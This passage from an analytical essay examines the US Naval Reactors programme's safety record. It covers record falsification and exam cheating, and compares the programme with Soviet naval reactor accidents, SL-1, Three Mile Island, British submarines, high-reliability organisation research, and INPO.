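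The Navy also found problems with the hull and piping. *Thresher* had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the yard, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, and 14 percent fell below standard. If the rest were similar, the submarine went to sea with about 400 substandard joints. Rickover told Congress that the cause was the whole approach to design, construction and inspection rather than a single joint.

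Two months after the loss, the Navy began the submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE. It covers everything exposed to sea pressure and everything a crew needs to recover from flooding. Another part of the Navy runs SUBSAFE, and NR remains responsible for the reactor. Builders must keep records that trace each part from the manufacturer to its place in the ship. Auditors check each submarine before its sea trials and also check the organisations that do the work. Eccles describes three separate authorities within SUBSAFE, for the programme, technical standards, and safety and quality. NR gives all three responsibilities to one director.

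The statistical evidence for SUBSAFE is stronger than for NR. The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 21 more by now, but it has lost only *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 men before it had received SUBSAFE certification. Investigators never established why it sank. Luck could not plausibly explain a fall this large, although SUBSAFE may not deserve all the credit, because the Navy also replaced its older submarines and improved its navigation and training. NR has no earlier period to compare with, since it has run the Navy's reactors from the start.

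*Scorpion*'s reactor fuel has not leaked either. The cladding corrodes by only a few millionths of an inch a year in seawater, so Mueller and colleagues expect the fuel in both wrecks to stay intact indefinitely. In 2005, the submarine *San Francisco* hit an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died and most of the crew were hurt, but the reactor survived and the ship returned to Guam under its own power. These cases are good evidence that the fuel and reactor structure are strong, which is a large part of NR's safety claim.

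### False records and copied answers

In September 2007, a routine inspection of the submarine *Hampton* found that sailors had skipped daily chemistry checks on the reactor's cooling water and then invented the missing results. The Navy removed the captain the following month and disciplined several crew members. It reported no damage to the reactor and no danger to the public.

Poor water chemistry does its harm slowly, by speeding up corrosion, which can weaken pipes over the years and makes the water more radioactive. Some missed checks were therefore unlikely to cause an accident, and *Hampton* does not count against the claim that there has never been one. But it weakens the evidence for that claim, because NR looks for trends in its ships' records, and invented readings make a plant look healthy. Inspectors caught this case, but nobody knows how many similar cases they missed.

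The cheating at the training site in Charleston, South Carolina, where students train on the reactors of moored submarines, was worse in this respect. In February 2014, the Navy announced that experienced enlisted sailors had been sharing the answers to a written examination they had to pass to become senior supervisors there. A sailor who was offered the answers had reported it.

The Navy first suspected about 30 people. By August it had implicated 78, was removing at least 34 of them, and had traced the cheating back to at least 2007. If headquarters inspected each training site every two years as scheduled, its teams visited Charleston at least three times during those seven years without discovering the cheating.

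The sailors who cheated had already qualified on ships, and the written exam was only one part of their new qualification. NR reported no harm to a reactor, so the cheating at Charleston does not contradict the accident record. But these sailors supervised and taught the next generation of operators, at a site under unusually close supervision. NR's defenders often cite its examinations and audits as reasons to trust it, and both failed at Charleston for years, until a sailor reported the cheating.

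### Leaks, welds and castings

The submarine *Houston* leaked slightly radioactive water from a valve for about two years, in ports that included Guam, Hawaii and several in Japan. Workers found the leak during maintenance in Hawaii in July 2008. The Navy estimated the total at less than 10 millionths of a curie, under 1 percent of the 0.002 curie that NR gives as its annual ceiling, so the leak was no threat to the core or to public health. It fits NR's published totals, but it shows that a ship can leak for two years unnoticed, because harbour monitoring cannot detect amounts this small.

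A leak inside a ship can be more serious, because the escaping water cools the core. In 1973, *Guardfish* reportedly had such a leak while submerged. The crew surfaced and aired out the submarine, and four sailors went to hospital for monitoring. Such a leak means that one of the barriers NR relies on has failed, but it is not in itself a reactor accident.

More recent problems have come from the shipyards. In September 2024, the company that owns the Newport News shipyard in Virginia told the Navy that some of its welders had knowingly skipped required steps. The Navy identified 26 affected ships. Most were still under construction, but three were in service: the aircraft carrier *George Washington* and the submarines *New Jersey* and *Hyman G. Rickover*. The Navy said the welds on those three were not on parts that affected the ship's safety.

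If that assessment is right, the case does not count against the reactors. It is still uncomfortable for NR because it shows that workers at Newport News, where NR keeps its own inspectors, could break the rules repeatedly before anyone stopped them. The company said its own people had reported the problem.

A foundry in Tacoma, Washington, deceived the Navy for much longer. From 1985 to 2017, its head metallurgist falsified strength and toughness test results for steel castings used in submarine hulls. A laboratory colleague noticed an altered test card in 2017. The metallurgist pleaded guilty in 2021, and the Navy had to spend heavily to check the affected submarines. The castings were hull parts, so the failure was in SUBSAFE's system, not NR's, and it caused no submarine losses. But NR also traces critical parts through suppliers' paperwork. For 32 years, the Navy's auditors could trace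 these castings back to the foundry through their records and find a complete set of test results, many of which were false.

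## Comparisons with other reactor programmes

NR's inspectors missed the cheating at Charleston for seven years, and no reactor was damaged. Lapses at other navies and power companies have had worse consequences. If discipline protects NR's reactors, programmes with less discipline should have had more accidents, from causes that NR's rules address.

### The Soviet navy

The Soviet naval reactor programme was the closest match to NR in scale and purpose. The Soviet Union and Russia built 255 nuclear-powered naval vessels, many with two reactors (Reistad and Ølgaard, 2006, *Inventory and Source Term Evaluation of Russian Nuclear Power Plants*). Most used pressurised-water reactors, as NR's did. The first Soviet nuclear submarine joined the fleet in December 1958, less than four years after *Nautilus* got under way.

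On 4 July 1961, the missile submarine *K-19* was on exercise in the North Atlantic when a pipe in one reactor's primary loop cracked. The pressure fell, the cooling water boiled and the control system shut the reactor down. Decay heat then raised the fuel to about 800 °C, and the plant had no working emergency cooling. *Accidents in Nuclear Ships* (Ølgaard, 1996) cites some accounts that the builders left it out to save time and another that they installed a system that failed. The crew improvised a replacement from the drinking-water supply. Teams of three welded it together inside the reactor compartment, working five to ten minutes at a time in gas masks and raincoats. The improvised system cooled the core, but seven men died within about ten days and an eighth died three months later.

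In Ølgaard's account, the probable cause was an earlier pressure test. The gauges did not work, and the pressure reached about 400 atmospheres, twice what the pipes were meant to hold. The captain, who was in charge of the test, did not report the mistake, so nobody repaired the damage.

Ilyin, Kochetkov and colleagues (2023) give a different version in *Health Effects of Onboard Radiation Accidents in the Soviet Nuclear Submarines*, a Russian medical review. In their account, the tube to a pressure gauge burst, and the gauge read zero although the loop still held 150 of its normal 200 atmospheres. The officers trusted the gauge without checking whether the pressure and temperature were out of bounds. Their men then opened the pressurised loop to connect the new cooling, releasing radioactive steam. If this is right, the response caused much of the harm. Ølgaard's evidence counts against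 this account, because the high radiation levels suggest the fuel was already damaged before the new cooling started.

*K-27* used a liquid lead-bismuth alloy as coolant. Steam leaking into the alloy formed oxide particles that could block the flow through the core, so the reactor's designer required regular cleaning. In May 1968 a cleaning was due, but the navy ordered the submarine to sea over its officers' protests. On 24 May, at full power, particles blocked part of one core and at least a fifth of its fuel elements overheated. Ølgaard cites two death tolls, five and nine, from different sources. Ilyin and colleagues count four deaths from radiation.

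On 10 August 1985, workers at a shipyard in Chazhma Bay, near Vladivostok, had just refuelled the submarine *K-431*, but the reactor's lid was not sitting properly. They lifted it again with the control rods attached. A beam above the lid should have stopped it from rising too far, but they had put the beam in the wrong place. The rods came out of a core full of fresh fuel, and the chain reaction grew out of control. The steam explosion killed ten people, threw fuel out of the submarine and started a fire that burned for four hours. About 290 people received excessive radiation doses, according to Ilyin and colleagues.

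Almost the same accident had happened at a yard in Severodvinsk in February 1965. Workers refuelling *K-11* had to reseat the reactor lid, but they set the beam too high and pulled out the control rods. By one account, they did not understand what had happened and pulled the rods out again a few days later.

Reistad and Ølgaard describe three other runaway chain reactions in Soviet shipyards. In 1968, a test drove the control rods of *K-140* out of the core instead of in because someone had wired them incorrectly. In 1970, a water test on the unfinished *K-320* lifted improperly fastened temporary rods. In 1980, shipyard staff switched on the rod drives of *K-222* while the crew were at lunch. In all five cases the reactor was supposed to be off, and the control system that should have stopped the reaction was not working.

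These shipyard accidents are better evidence about organisation than the accidents at sea. Reactor design also contributed. Reistad and Ølgaard cite a claim that the lid accident could not happen on later submarines. But the navy had twenty years to warn its yards about the beam. NR's incident reports are meant to spread such warnings, and its test programme requires technicians to calibrate the instruments before a crew starts a new reactor.

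### How large the gap is

Ølgaard estimated that Soviet and Russian ships had accumulated 7,700 reactor-years by 1994, compared with 3,600 for American ships and 500 for British and French ships combined. The number of Soviet accidents is less certain. Ølgaard counted 16 nuclear accidents, including three in which liquid-metal coolant froze. Reistad and Ølgaard listed 11 in which a loss of cooling or a runaway reaction damaged the fuel, and Ilyin and colleagues counted 8 severe accidents.

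The table shows the Soviet accident rate under each count and the probability that the other navies would have had no accidents at that rate.

| Soviet accidents | Rate per reactor-year | Chance of none in 3,600 US reactor-years | Chance of none in 500 British and French reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 in 480 | 1 in 1,800 | 35% |
| 11 | 1 in 700 | 1 in 170 | 49% |
| 8 | 1 in 960 | 1 in 42 | 59% |

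Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the American record, even on the lowest count. Ølgaard's American total looks too low, because NR reported more than 5,400 reactor-years in 2003 and has added only about 100 a year since. A higher total would make luck an even less likely explanation.

These figures are uncertain mainly because of secrecy. In August 2003, *Bellona demands declassification of accidents aboard Soviet submarines* (Alimov, 2003) reported that an environmental group knew of at least 15 Soviet submarines with reactor accidents. At the time, a journalist was about to go to court to open the navy's files for 1961 to 1985. An earlier Russian medical register had listed only five submarine accidents and 12 deaths. Ilyin and colleagues, who count 25 deaths, attribute the register's low numbers to restricted records.

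They also say that Soviet surface ships never had a significant reactor accident. Yet Reistad and Ølgaard describe how the water drained out of a reactor on the icebreaker *Lenin* in the 1960s, probably because of an operator's error. Afterwards, 125 of the reactor's 219 fuel elements could not be removed.

Ølgaard warned that the public record might be missing more Western accidents than Russian ones. Ilyin and colleagues cite a Russian book's claim that reactor plants caused a third of American submarine accidents, but they acknowledge that no scientific study analyses those events. A hidden American accident as destructive as Chazhma Bay is very unlikely, for the same reasons that NR's claim is credible. Hidden minor fuel damage in American reactors would narrow the gap only if the Soviet count left out similar cases.

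The US and Soviet programmes differed in much more than discipline. Reistad and Ølgaard suggest that the Soviet navy put rapid growth ahead of safety, tested its early reactors too little and adopted liquid-metal cooling before the technology was ready. They also describe its safety culture as "not impressive". They give rates of 0.33 accidents per submarine built in the first generation, 0.10 in the second and 0.07 in the third, against 0.71 for submarines with liquid-metal reactors. They evidently calculated these rates from a shorter list than the 110 incidents in the same study, and newer submarines had spent fewer years at sea. Even so, the pattern suggests that design and coolant mattered a great deal.

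The size of the Soviet fleet can explain why it had many accidents, but not why it had more per reactor-year than the US fleet, unless the navy grew faster than it could train people and build yards. Haste is a better explanation. NR hurried too, but it ran the *Nautilus* prototype at length before the submarine sailed.

### SL-1

The US Army's accident is a useful comparison because it happened under the same Atomic Energy Commission and at the same Idaho test site as NR's first reactor. SL-1 was a small boiling-water reactor, producing about 3 megawatts of heat, intended for remote Arctic radar stations. On the evening of 3 January 1961, three servicemen were reconnecting its control rods to their drives after a shutdown. The job required one of them to lift the central rod about 4 inches by hand, but he lifted it about 20 inches.

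That raised the reactor's reactivity to roughly 0.02, around three times the 0.0065 at which a chain reaction can grow without delayed neutrons. Within a few thousandths of a second, the power was thousands of times its normal level. Some of the fuel vaporised, and steam drove the water above the core into the lid. The reactor vessel rose about 9 feet, and all three men died.

Nobody knows why he lifted the rod so far. SL-1's rods had often stuck in the preceding months, so he may have been pulling hard on one that suddenly came free.

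NR's stuck-rod rule would have ruled out SL-1, a reactor that a single control rod could start. The reactor's neutron-absorbing boron strips had also started to crumble, which further reduced its shutdown margin. Its control rods were sticking too, but the operators kept running it despite these faults. NR's rules on repairs would probably have required a plant in that condition to shut down.

Training is a weaker explanation. Other SL-1 operators told investigators they knew that pulling out the central rod would start the reactor, and had joked about doing it if the Russians came. An NR instructor would have asked a student what would happen if he lifted the rod too far, and the three men on shift, one of them the shift supervisor, could have answered. But their written instructions did not warn them about the danger, and nobody from Combustion Engineering, the company that operated the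 plant for the government, was supervising the night shift.

The Army also wanted a different kind of reactor from the Navy's, one cheap and simple enough for a few soldiers to run in the Arctic, and a small number of powerful control rods suited that purpose. The Army built only eight reactors, so a single accident is weak evidence about its underlying accident rate. But SL-1 is evidence against the idea that NR's reactors are safe because they are small. It had a tiny fraction of a submarine reactor's power, and its accident still killed everyone in the building.

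### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island power station. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves shut, and the steam generators soon boiled dry. The primary loop heated up, a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. The relief valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

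The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. By now emergency pumps were forcing water into the loop. Steam forming elsewhere in the loop was pushing water into the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the loop at the right pressure. The operators saw the level in the tank rising, concluded that the loop was too full, and cut back the emergency flow.

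An hour and forty minutes into the accident at Three Mile Island, the operators turned off the last of the main coolant pumps, which were shaking badly. The water level then fell below the top of the core, and about half the core melted. The containment building held most of the radioactivity, and nobody died of radiation sickness.

With about 150 alarms on, the printer that recorded them fell more than two hours behind. NR's reluctance to run a plant with unresolved alarms would probably have helped. The relief valve had been leaking for weeks, so the pipe below it was already hotter than the procedures allowed. When the operators saw a high temperature there that morning, they blamed the old leak. If they had already repaired the valve or shut it off, they could not have explained the reading that way.

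All four men in the control room when the Three Mile Island accident began had served in the nuclear Navy. NR had selected and trained them before the power company hired them, yet they misread the plant. This counts against the view that selection matters most. It fits better with Rickover's claim that each part of his programme depended on the others, because these men no longer had NR's procedures, control panels or engineers to support them.

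They also had not received a warning that could have helped. Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had stuck open at a similar power station in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. Their reactor was at low power, and they found the open valve in time. Engineers at the company that made both reactors called for clearer instructions, but Three Mile Island received none before the accident. The industry later created an institute partly to spread such lessons.

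In August 1979, Rickover wrote a paper on the differences between naval and commercial plants. NASA cites it as a companion to his testimony, in which he had stressed training on working reactors. Power companies relied heavily on simulators, and the one that the Three Mile Island operators used could not reproduce the accident they faced.

The physical differences are also large. Unit 2 could produce about 2,770 megawatts of heat, so its decay heat just after shutdown was about 180 megawatts. Reistad and Ølgaard cite 72 megawatts for an early Soviet submarine reactor, which implies about 5 megawatts of decay heat. A small reactor contains less radioactivity to release, but it holds less water, and its fuel can still overheat, as it did on *K-19*. Size therefore helps explain why a naval accident would do less harm, but it is a weaker explanation of why NR has not had one.

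Standardisation is another possible reason. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear-Powered Ships*, the American navy's record owes much to standard plants and maintenance as well as to good training. American power companies had bought many different designs, so lessons from one control room did not always apply in another. Unlike NR, they also earned money by running their reactors.

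On numbers alone, NR's lead over the civilian industry is much less clear than its lead over the Soviet navy. American power stations have had one major accident, at Three Mile Island, in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At that rate, NR would have had a 21 percent chance of completing its 7,700 reactor-years without an accident. Counting the partial melting of fuel in 1966 at Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled power reactor near Detroit, as a second accident would double the civilian rate and lower that chance to about 5 percent.

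### The British navy

Britain's first nuclear submarine, HMS *Dreadnought*, entered service in 1963 with an American reactor from NR's programme. Rolls-Royce then developed a British one, which first ran in 1965, four years late. The Royal Navy kept using pressurised water reactors and tested their cores on land at Dounreay, in Scotland. According to the World Nuclear Association, neither Britain nor France has had a nuclear plant accident at sea or in port.

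Unlike NR, the British programme has a separate nuclear safety regulator inside the Ministry of Defence. In 2009 the regulator compared the reactor then in service with good practice elsewhere. It found serious shortcomings in how the plant would cope with a loss of coolant and in how a submarine would control its depth after an emergency shutdown. Losing reactor power at depth was also the problem in the *Thresher* disaster. The assessment became public in 2011, after a freedom of information request. That year the government chose a new reactor based on an American design, which the defence secretary said offered a "better safety outlook".

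The regulator found these weaknesses despite a clean accident record. NR may know of similar ones in its own reactors, but no outside body publishes an assessment of them.

Other British problems also did not become accidents. In 2000, a cracked pipe in HMS *Tireless*'s primary loop kept the submarine in Gibraltar for almost a year, and the navy had to check its other attack submarines for the same fault. In January 2012, operators at Dounreay found radioactivity that had escaped into the test reactor's cooling water through a microscopic hole in the fuel cladding. The navy refuelled HMS *Vanguard* early as a precaution, and the response cost £270 million.

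The Dounreay case supports Rickover's belief in full-scale prototypes, since the warning came from a reactor on land. It also shows that secrecy can hide such warnings, as the government did not tell the public until 2014. Even this might need explaining under GAO's stricter definition. Britain closed the test reactor in 2015 and is relying on computer models for its next design.

The British and French records are too short to show that a navy can avoid reactor accidents without an office as powerful as NR. As the table shows, even at the Soviet accident rate the two navies would have had between a 35 and a 59 percent chance of a clean record by 1994. Britain also started with American technology, and its small fleet never had to expand at the Soviet pace.

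### Separating organisation from everything else

These programmes all differed from NR in more than organisation. Comparing reactor accidents with other accidents in the same fleets partly controls for these differences. A shortage of money, rushed construction or poor shipyards should cause fires and flooding as well as reactor accidents, while NR's discipline should mainly affect reactor safety.

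Ølgaard's figures allow a rough test of whether Western navies had fewer reactor accidents only because their submarines were safer in general. Apart from reactor accidents, he counts 19 Soviet events in 7,700 reactor-years and 6 Western ones in 4,100. Most Soviet submarines had two reactors, so the Soviet rate per ship was roughly three times the Western one. If the Soviet rate of reactor accidents had also been three times the Western one, Western navies would have expected nearly three reactor accidents by 1994. They had none, which would happen by luck about 6 percent of the time. This suggests that something specific to the reactors made a difference, but the numbers are small and Western records may be incomplete.

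NR's safety record could be due to design as easily as discipline, and the two are hard to separate. Rickover's office chose water over sodium, applied the stuck-rod rule and decided how long to run the prototype. If NR's record is due to better reactors, we still have to explain why NR built better reactors. Money and American industry can be only part of the explanation, because the Army had access to both when it built SL-1.

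The accidents are evidence that poor organisation can destroy a reactor, but they are weaker evidence that NR's particular methods are the best protection. The order to send *K-27* to sea without cleaning its coolant and the failure to learn from *K-11* were management failures, whatever the design. Yet an organisation could avoid both mistakes without interviewing every officer or sending its director pink copies of every letter. NR adopted its practices together, so we cannot tell from its record which matter most. Organisations that copied some of the practices but not others offer a better test.

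## Studies of the programme and attempts to copy it

Anyone who wants to copy NR has to know which of its practices prevent accidents. Organisation researchers have studied similar questions since the 1980s. Some did fieldwork on nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, but they studied the flight decks rather than the reactors.

### What the Berkeley group saw

In 1984, three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that did hazardous work every day but had few accidents. They were Todd La Porte, a political scientist and former Marine Corps pilot; Karlene Roberts, a psychologist; and Gene Rochlin, a physicist, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. Researchers now use their term, high-reliability organisation, for any organisation that runs hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents.

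The team followed two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, *Carl Vinson* and *Enterprise*, through training and across the Pacific. Roberts's *Advancing Organizational Reliability* lists one nuclear plant among the team's original cases, but it was Diablo Canyon, a civilian power station in California.

The flight deck ran on almost the opposite principles to NR. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reported that nearly the whole crew changed about every forty months, and that officers were generalists who regularly moved to unfamiliar jobs. Nobody had written down how the whole operation fitted together, so people learned it at sea. Even the most junior sailor on deck could stop flight operations without asking anyone, and his superiors would not punish him if he was wrong.

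The team found that the constant turnover caused strain but also helped. Newcomers questioned routines, experienced petty officers defended them, and nearly everyone was teaching and learning at the same time. Rickover thought rotation ruined engineers, and he wanted decisions in writing. Since both approaches worked on the same ships, neither can be necessary for every kind of dangerous work. The approaches may differ because the Navy can lose an aircraft and learn from it, but NR could not accept losing a reactor as a way to learn.

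The flight deck resembled NR most in its overlapping checks. Before an aircraft lands, sailors must set four separate machines for its weight so that cables can catch it. As many as a dozen people listened to the settings and spoke up if one sounded wrong. By April 1987 aircraft had landed on *Enterprise* 250,000 times, which took about a million settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft to a setting error. By the 3/n rule, the upper limit is about three losses per million settings. A carrier can make a thousand settings in a day, so its record provides stronger evidence than NR can offer about reactor accidents. But the Navy did not record errors that someone corrected in time, so nobody can tell how often the cross-checks prevented a loss.

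Rochlin and colleagues also saw how easily the system could weaken. When the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's training to save money, the risks to the crew and equipment visibly rose. *Enterprise* ran aground off San Diego, perhaps partly because it was in an unusually demanding exercise. Roberts later acknowledged that the group had studied only parts of larger organisations, and a carrier that lands aircraft well can still run aground.

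### Bierly and Spender on submarines

Paul Bierly and J.-C. Spender's 1995 article on culture and the nuclear submarine examines a subject closer to NR. It belongs to a line of research on a paradox described in Talking About Organizations' *Culture and High Reliability*. A complicated plant needs central control because no small group understands all of it, but when its parts depend closely on each other, people on the spot must be able to act before a fault spreads.

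Bierly and Spender argued that the submarine force's culture let an isolated crew act alone and still decide much as headquarters would have, because Rickover's selection, training and constant questioning gave crews the same habits of thought as headquarters. This is plausible and fits Rickover's insistence that operators understand the reason for each step. But a study of one successful programme cannot separate the effect of its culture from that of its reactors, funding or long experience.

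Bierly, Gallagher and Spender (2008) used a better research design in *Innovation and Learning in High-Reliability Organizations*, comparing American and Russian attack submarines from 1970 to 2000. They credit the US Navy with a "platform strategy" that let it improve its submarines module by module while keeping them reliable. NR's rule that designers may depart from an existing design only for a clear benefit has a similar effect. The comparison still covers only two navies, which differed in many other ways.

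### Accidents as normal events

The sociologist Charles Perrow was much less hopeful. After the accident at Three Mile Island, he argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have accidents however hard people try to prevent them. He looked at two properties:

- **Interactive complexity.** Parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see at the time.
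- **Tight coupling.** One failure leads quickly to the next, with little time or slack to stop it.

Perrow put nuclear power stations in the most dangerous group, systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A university is complex but has time to correct its mistakes, while a dam is tightly coupled but can fail only in ways that engineers understand fairly well. He thought extra safety devices could make things worse, because each one adds another part that can interact with the rest, and because people take more risks when they think they have a backup.

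The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both schools on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long series of near misses in the military's files, although no weapon had ever exploded by accident and the case should have favoured the Berkeley group. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. Because of a wiring error, the alarm at a Wisconsin airfield gave the signal for pilots to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them by driving towards the runway with his lights flashing.

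Sagan concluded that Perrow was closer to the truth. He also found that secrecy and fear of blame had kept the military from learning from its mistakes. Nobody outside the government could repeat his study on naval reactors, because NR's incident reports are still not public. GAO's 1991 audit suggests that NR's near misses were milder than those Sagan studied, but the audit did not cover any ships.

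*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) points out that near misses may show how lucky everyone was or how well the remaining defences worked, so they can support either side. Similarly, NR's 7,700 reactor-years without an accident cannot prove Perrow wrong, because he did not say how often accidents should happen.

### Leveson's objections to both schools

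Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her colleagues think both schools misunderstood how engineers make things safe. Perrow sorted whole industries into categories that do not match their accident rates. He put airliners in his most dangerous group, but they rarely crash. He rated manufacturing as low-risk even though it includes oil refineries and chemical plants. He admitted in a footnote that he might have judged some industries' complexity partly from how often they had accidents, which would make his argument circular.

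Their main objection is that designers can choose how complex and tightly coupled a system is. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers keep aircraft far apart, which gives a controller time to correct a mistake. NR has done something similar by designing reactors in which most faults develop slowly. On this view, NR's safety record comes from both discipline and engineering that made its reactors less like the systems Perrow feared.

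Leveson and colleagues also distinguish reliability from safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but a system of reliable parts can still fail. The Mars Polar Lander was probably lost in 1999 because its software treated a brief signal from the unfolding legs as a landing and switched off the engines while the craft was still above the ground. Every part had worked as specified, so backup parts would not have helped.

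This distinction matters for the rule that lets a junior sailor stop flying. On a carrier, calling off a landing is nearly always safe, because the aircraft can go round again over an empty sea. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may fly into the path of another aircraft. A submarine's reactor is more like the airport, because a shutdown deep under water can put the ship in danger, as it probably did on *Thresher*. NR therefore could not rely on a simple rule that anyone may stop the plant.

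### The trouble with studying success

Leveson and colleagues add that the Berkeley group chose its cases because they had good safety records. Suppose researchers visit ten organisations without accidents and find that all ten hold oral examinations. The examinations explain very little if nine out of ten organisations that did have accidents also hold them. Roberts acknowledges that most research on high reliability still uses cases chosen this way.

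She also tells an old army story about useless habits. An officer watching a gun crew noticed that one man always stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched. Nobody could say why, until a veteran of the First World War explained that the man was holding horses that were no longer there. Some of NR's practices may be just as useless. We cannot tell from its record alone whether pink copies prevent accidents or merely survived from Rickover's time.

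Successful organisations may also have had easier conditions. Leveson and colleagues note that the Berkeley group observed carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flying in bad weather with little consequence. The organisations the group studied also understood their technology unusually well and changed it slowly. Most companies cannot wait for nearly complete knowledge before introducing something new, but neither could NR when it built *Nautilus*.

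It is hard to credit any one cause for the long-term fall in naval aircraft losses. The Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and 7 in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia. Training improved, but the Navy also introduced angled flight decks, better landing aids and more reliable aircraft, and it flew fewer aircraft overall.

SUBSAFE, the Navy's programme for preventing submarines from flooding, was the only organisation Leveson and colleagues found that had clearly put safety above everything else. They admired it but warned against copying it unchanged. A flooded submarine is useless for any mission, so SUBSAFE seldom has to choose between safety and the Navy's other aims. It also has no competitors, works within a military chain of command and rarely fails in public. NR shares most of these advantages but faces harder choices, because its reactors have to keep running as well as be safe.

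### Milton Shaw at the Atomic Energy Commission

Milton Shaw joined Rickover in 1950 and worked on *Nautilus* and the carrier *Enterprise*. In 1964 he took charge of reactor development at the Atomic Energy Commission, which gave him control of most of the government's money for civilian reactor research.

Shaw thought the national laboratories were undisciplined, so he moved technical decisions to Washington and made the laboratories follow detailed standards for materials, components and record-keeping. He also concentrated on fewer designs. He regarded the water-cooled reactors that power companies were buying as a proven technology and put most of his effort into a breeder reactor cooled by liquid sodium. A breeder makes more fuel than it uses, which was attractive because officials expected uranium to become scarce. Rickover had given up sodium after *Seawolf*, but this kind of breeder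 could not use water as a coolant because water slows neutrons too much.

Shaw's methods did produce a good machine. His main project, a large test reactor at Hanford in Washington state, started up in 1980 and ran well until 1992, but it was years late and cost several times the original estimate. Congress cancelled the next step, a breeder power station at Clinch River in Tennessee, in 1983. Shaw was only partly to blame for the cancellation. He had left ten years earlier, uranium had turned out to be plentiful, and President Carter had opposed the project because breeders make plutonium.

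Many laboratory scientists thought Shaw's rules suited construction better than research, because researchers often run experiments to find out what a specification should be. Their best example was a small reactor in Idaho, built to study what happens when a reactor loses its cooling water. Planning began in the early 1960s, but the first test with a nuclear core didn't take place until December 1978, less than four months before the Three Mile Island accident. Shaw's quality standards were one of several causes of the delay.

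The scientists also accused Shaw of taking money from safety research on water-cooled reactors to pay for the breeder. In small experiments in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, emergency water escaped from a model reactor before it could cool the core. Researchers wanted to investigate further, but Shaw thought the reactors were safe enough. Some scientists passed information to outside critics, and several testified about their doubts at public hearings. Shaw had departed seriously from Rickover's practice of testing at full scale and insisting on hearing bad news.

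Shaw's opponents at Oak Ridge also objected to his division's treatment of liquid-fuel reactors. The laboratory had run a small one from 1965 to 1969 and wanted to build a larger one, but the division judged the technology too immature and the Commission ended the programme. The laboratory's director, Alvin Weinberg, who had once taught Shaw, lost his job in 1973. Because the design had unsolved problems with corrosion and radioactive tritium, the decision was more defensible than it seems to the design's admirers, who still blame Shaw. But Shaw narrowed the choice much earlier than Rickover had, who kept two coolants in development until he had evidence from working plants.

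In 1973 the Commission's new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, moved safety research out of Shaw's division, and Shaw resigned. NR has never had to give up part of its responsibilities in this way.

Krahn argued that NR succeeded partly because it gave its contractors "technical direction" from engineers as good as their own, while the Energy Department and its predecessors relied on "management oversight". Shaw brought technical direction to one of those predecessors, and his experience suggests that it is not enough by itself. Rickover was building a particular machine for a customer with a deadline and remained responsible for it at sea, whereas Shaw directed research on machines that others would own and operate. Shaw also hadn't chosen or trained most of the people who had to follow his rules, and many of them did not believe in the rules.

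### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its first president was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral who had been the first captain of *Nautilus*. He hired many people from the nuclear Navy.

INPO sends a team to each power station about every two years. The team includes engineers from other companies, who watch people work and read the paperwork. INPO then grades the station and reports the results to its owner. It also circulates reports of faults and accredits training courses. It does not design reactors, choose a company's staff or have the legal power to shut a station down.

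INPO also applies pressure through the heads of the companies, who meet every year and learn how each other's stations scored, and through the industry's insurer, which takes the grades into account. The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any station could ruin all of them, which gave them a reason to put pressure on the weakest.

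Even so, this pressure worked slowly. INPO had repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom station in Pennsylvania before 1987, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut it down. INPO then wrote to the owner's directors blaming senior management, and the company's chairman and president soon left. INPO evidently had more influence after the regulator acted.

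The industry's performance improved a great deal. The average American reactor shut down automatically about seven times in 1980, and by 2000 it did so less than once a year. Reactors produced about 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90 percent in 2002. No American power station has had a core melt since INPO began.

The last of these facts is weaker evidence than it looks. American power stations had completed only about a tenth of their roughly 5,000 reactor-years when the Three Mile Island accident happened, but a single accident would have come that early about one time in ten even if the risk never changed. More importantly, the companies founded INPO because of the accident, so a comparison of the years before and after its founding was bound to favour INPO.

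The fall in automatic shutdowns is more convincing because they were common enough to measure, but INPO was not the only cause. After 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also demanded better control rooms, emergency procedures and simulators, and put inspectors at every station. Probabilistic risk assessment helped companies find weak points. Later, competition in electricity markets gave many owners more reason to avoid shutdowns, and companies that were good at running reactors bought stations from others. All the stations joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with.

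INPO's inspections also missed serious corrosion at the Davis-Besse station in Ohio, where a relief valve had stuck open 18 months before Three Mile Island. In March 2002, workers there found that leaking acidic water had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving less than a centimetre of stainless-steel lining to hold back the cooling water. The leak had produced visible deposits for years, and the managers had put off a proper inspection to keep the reactor running.

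### NASA and the *Columbia* board

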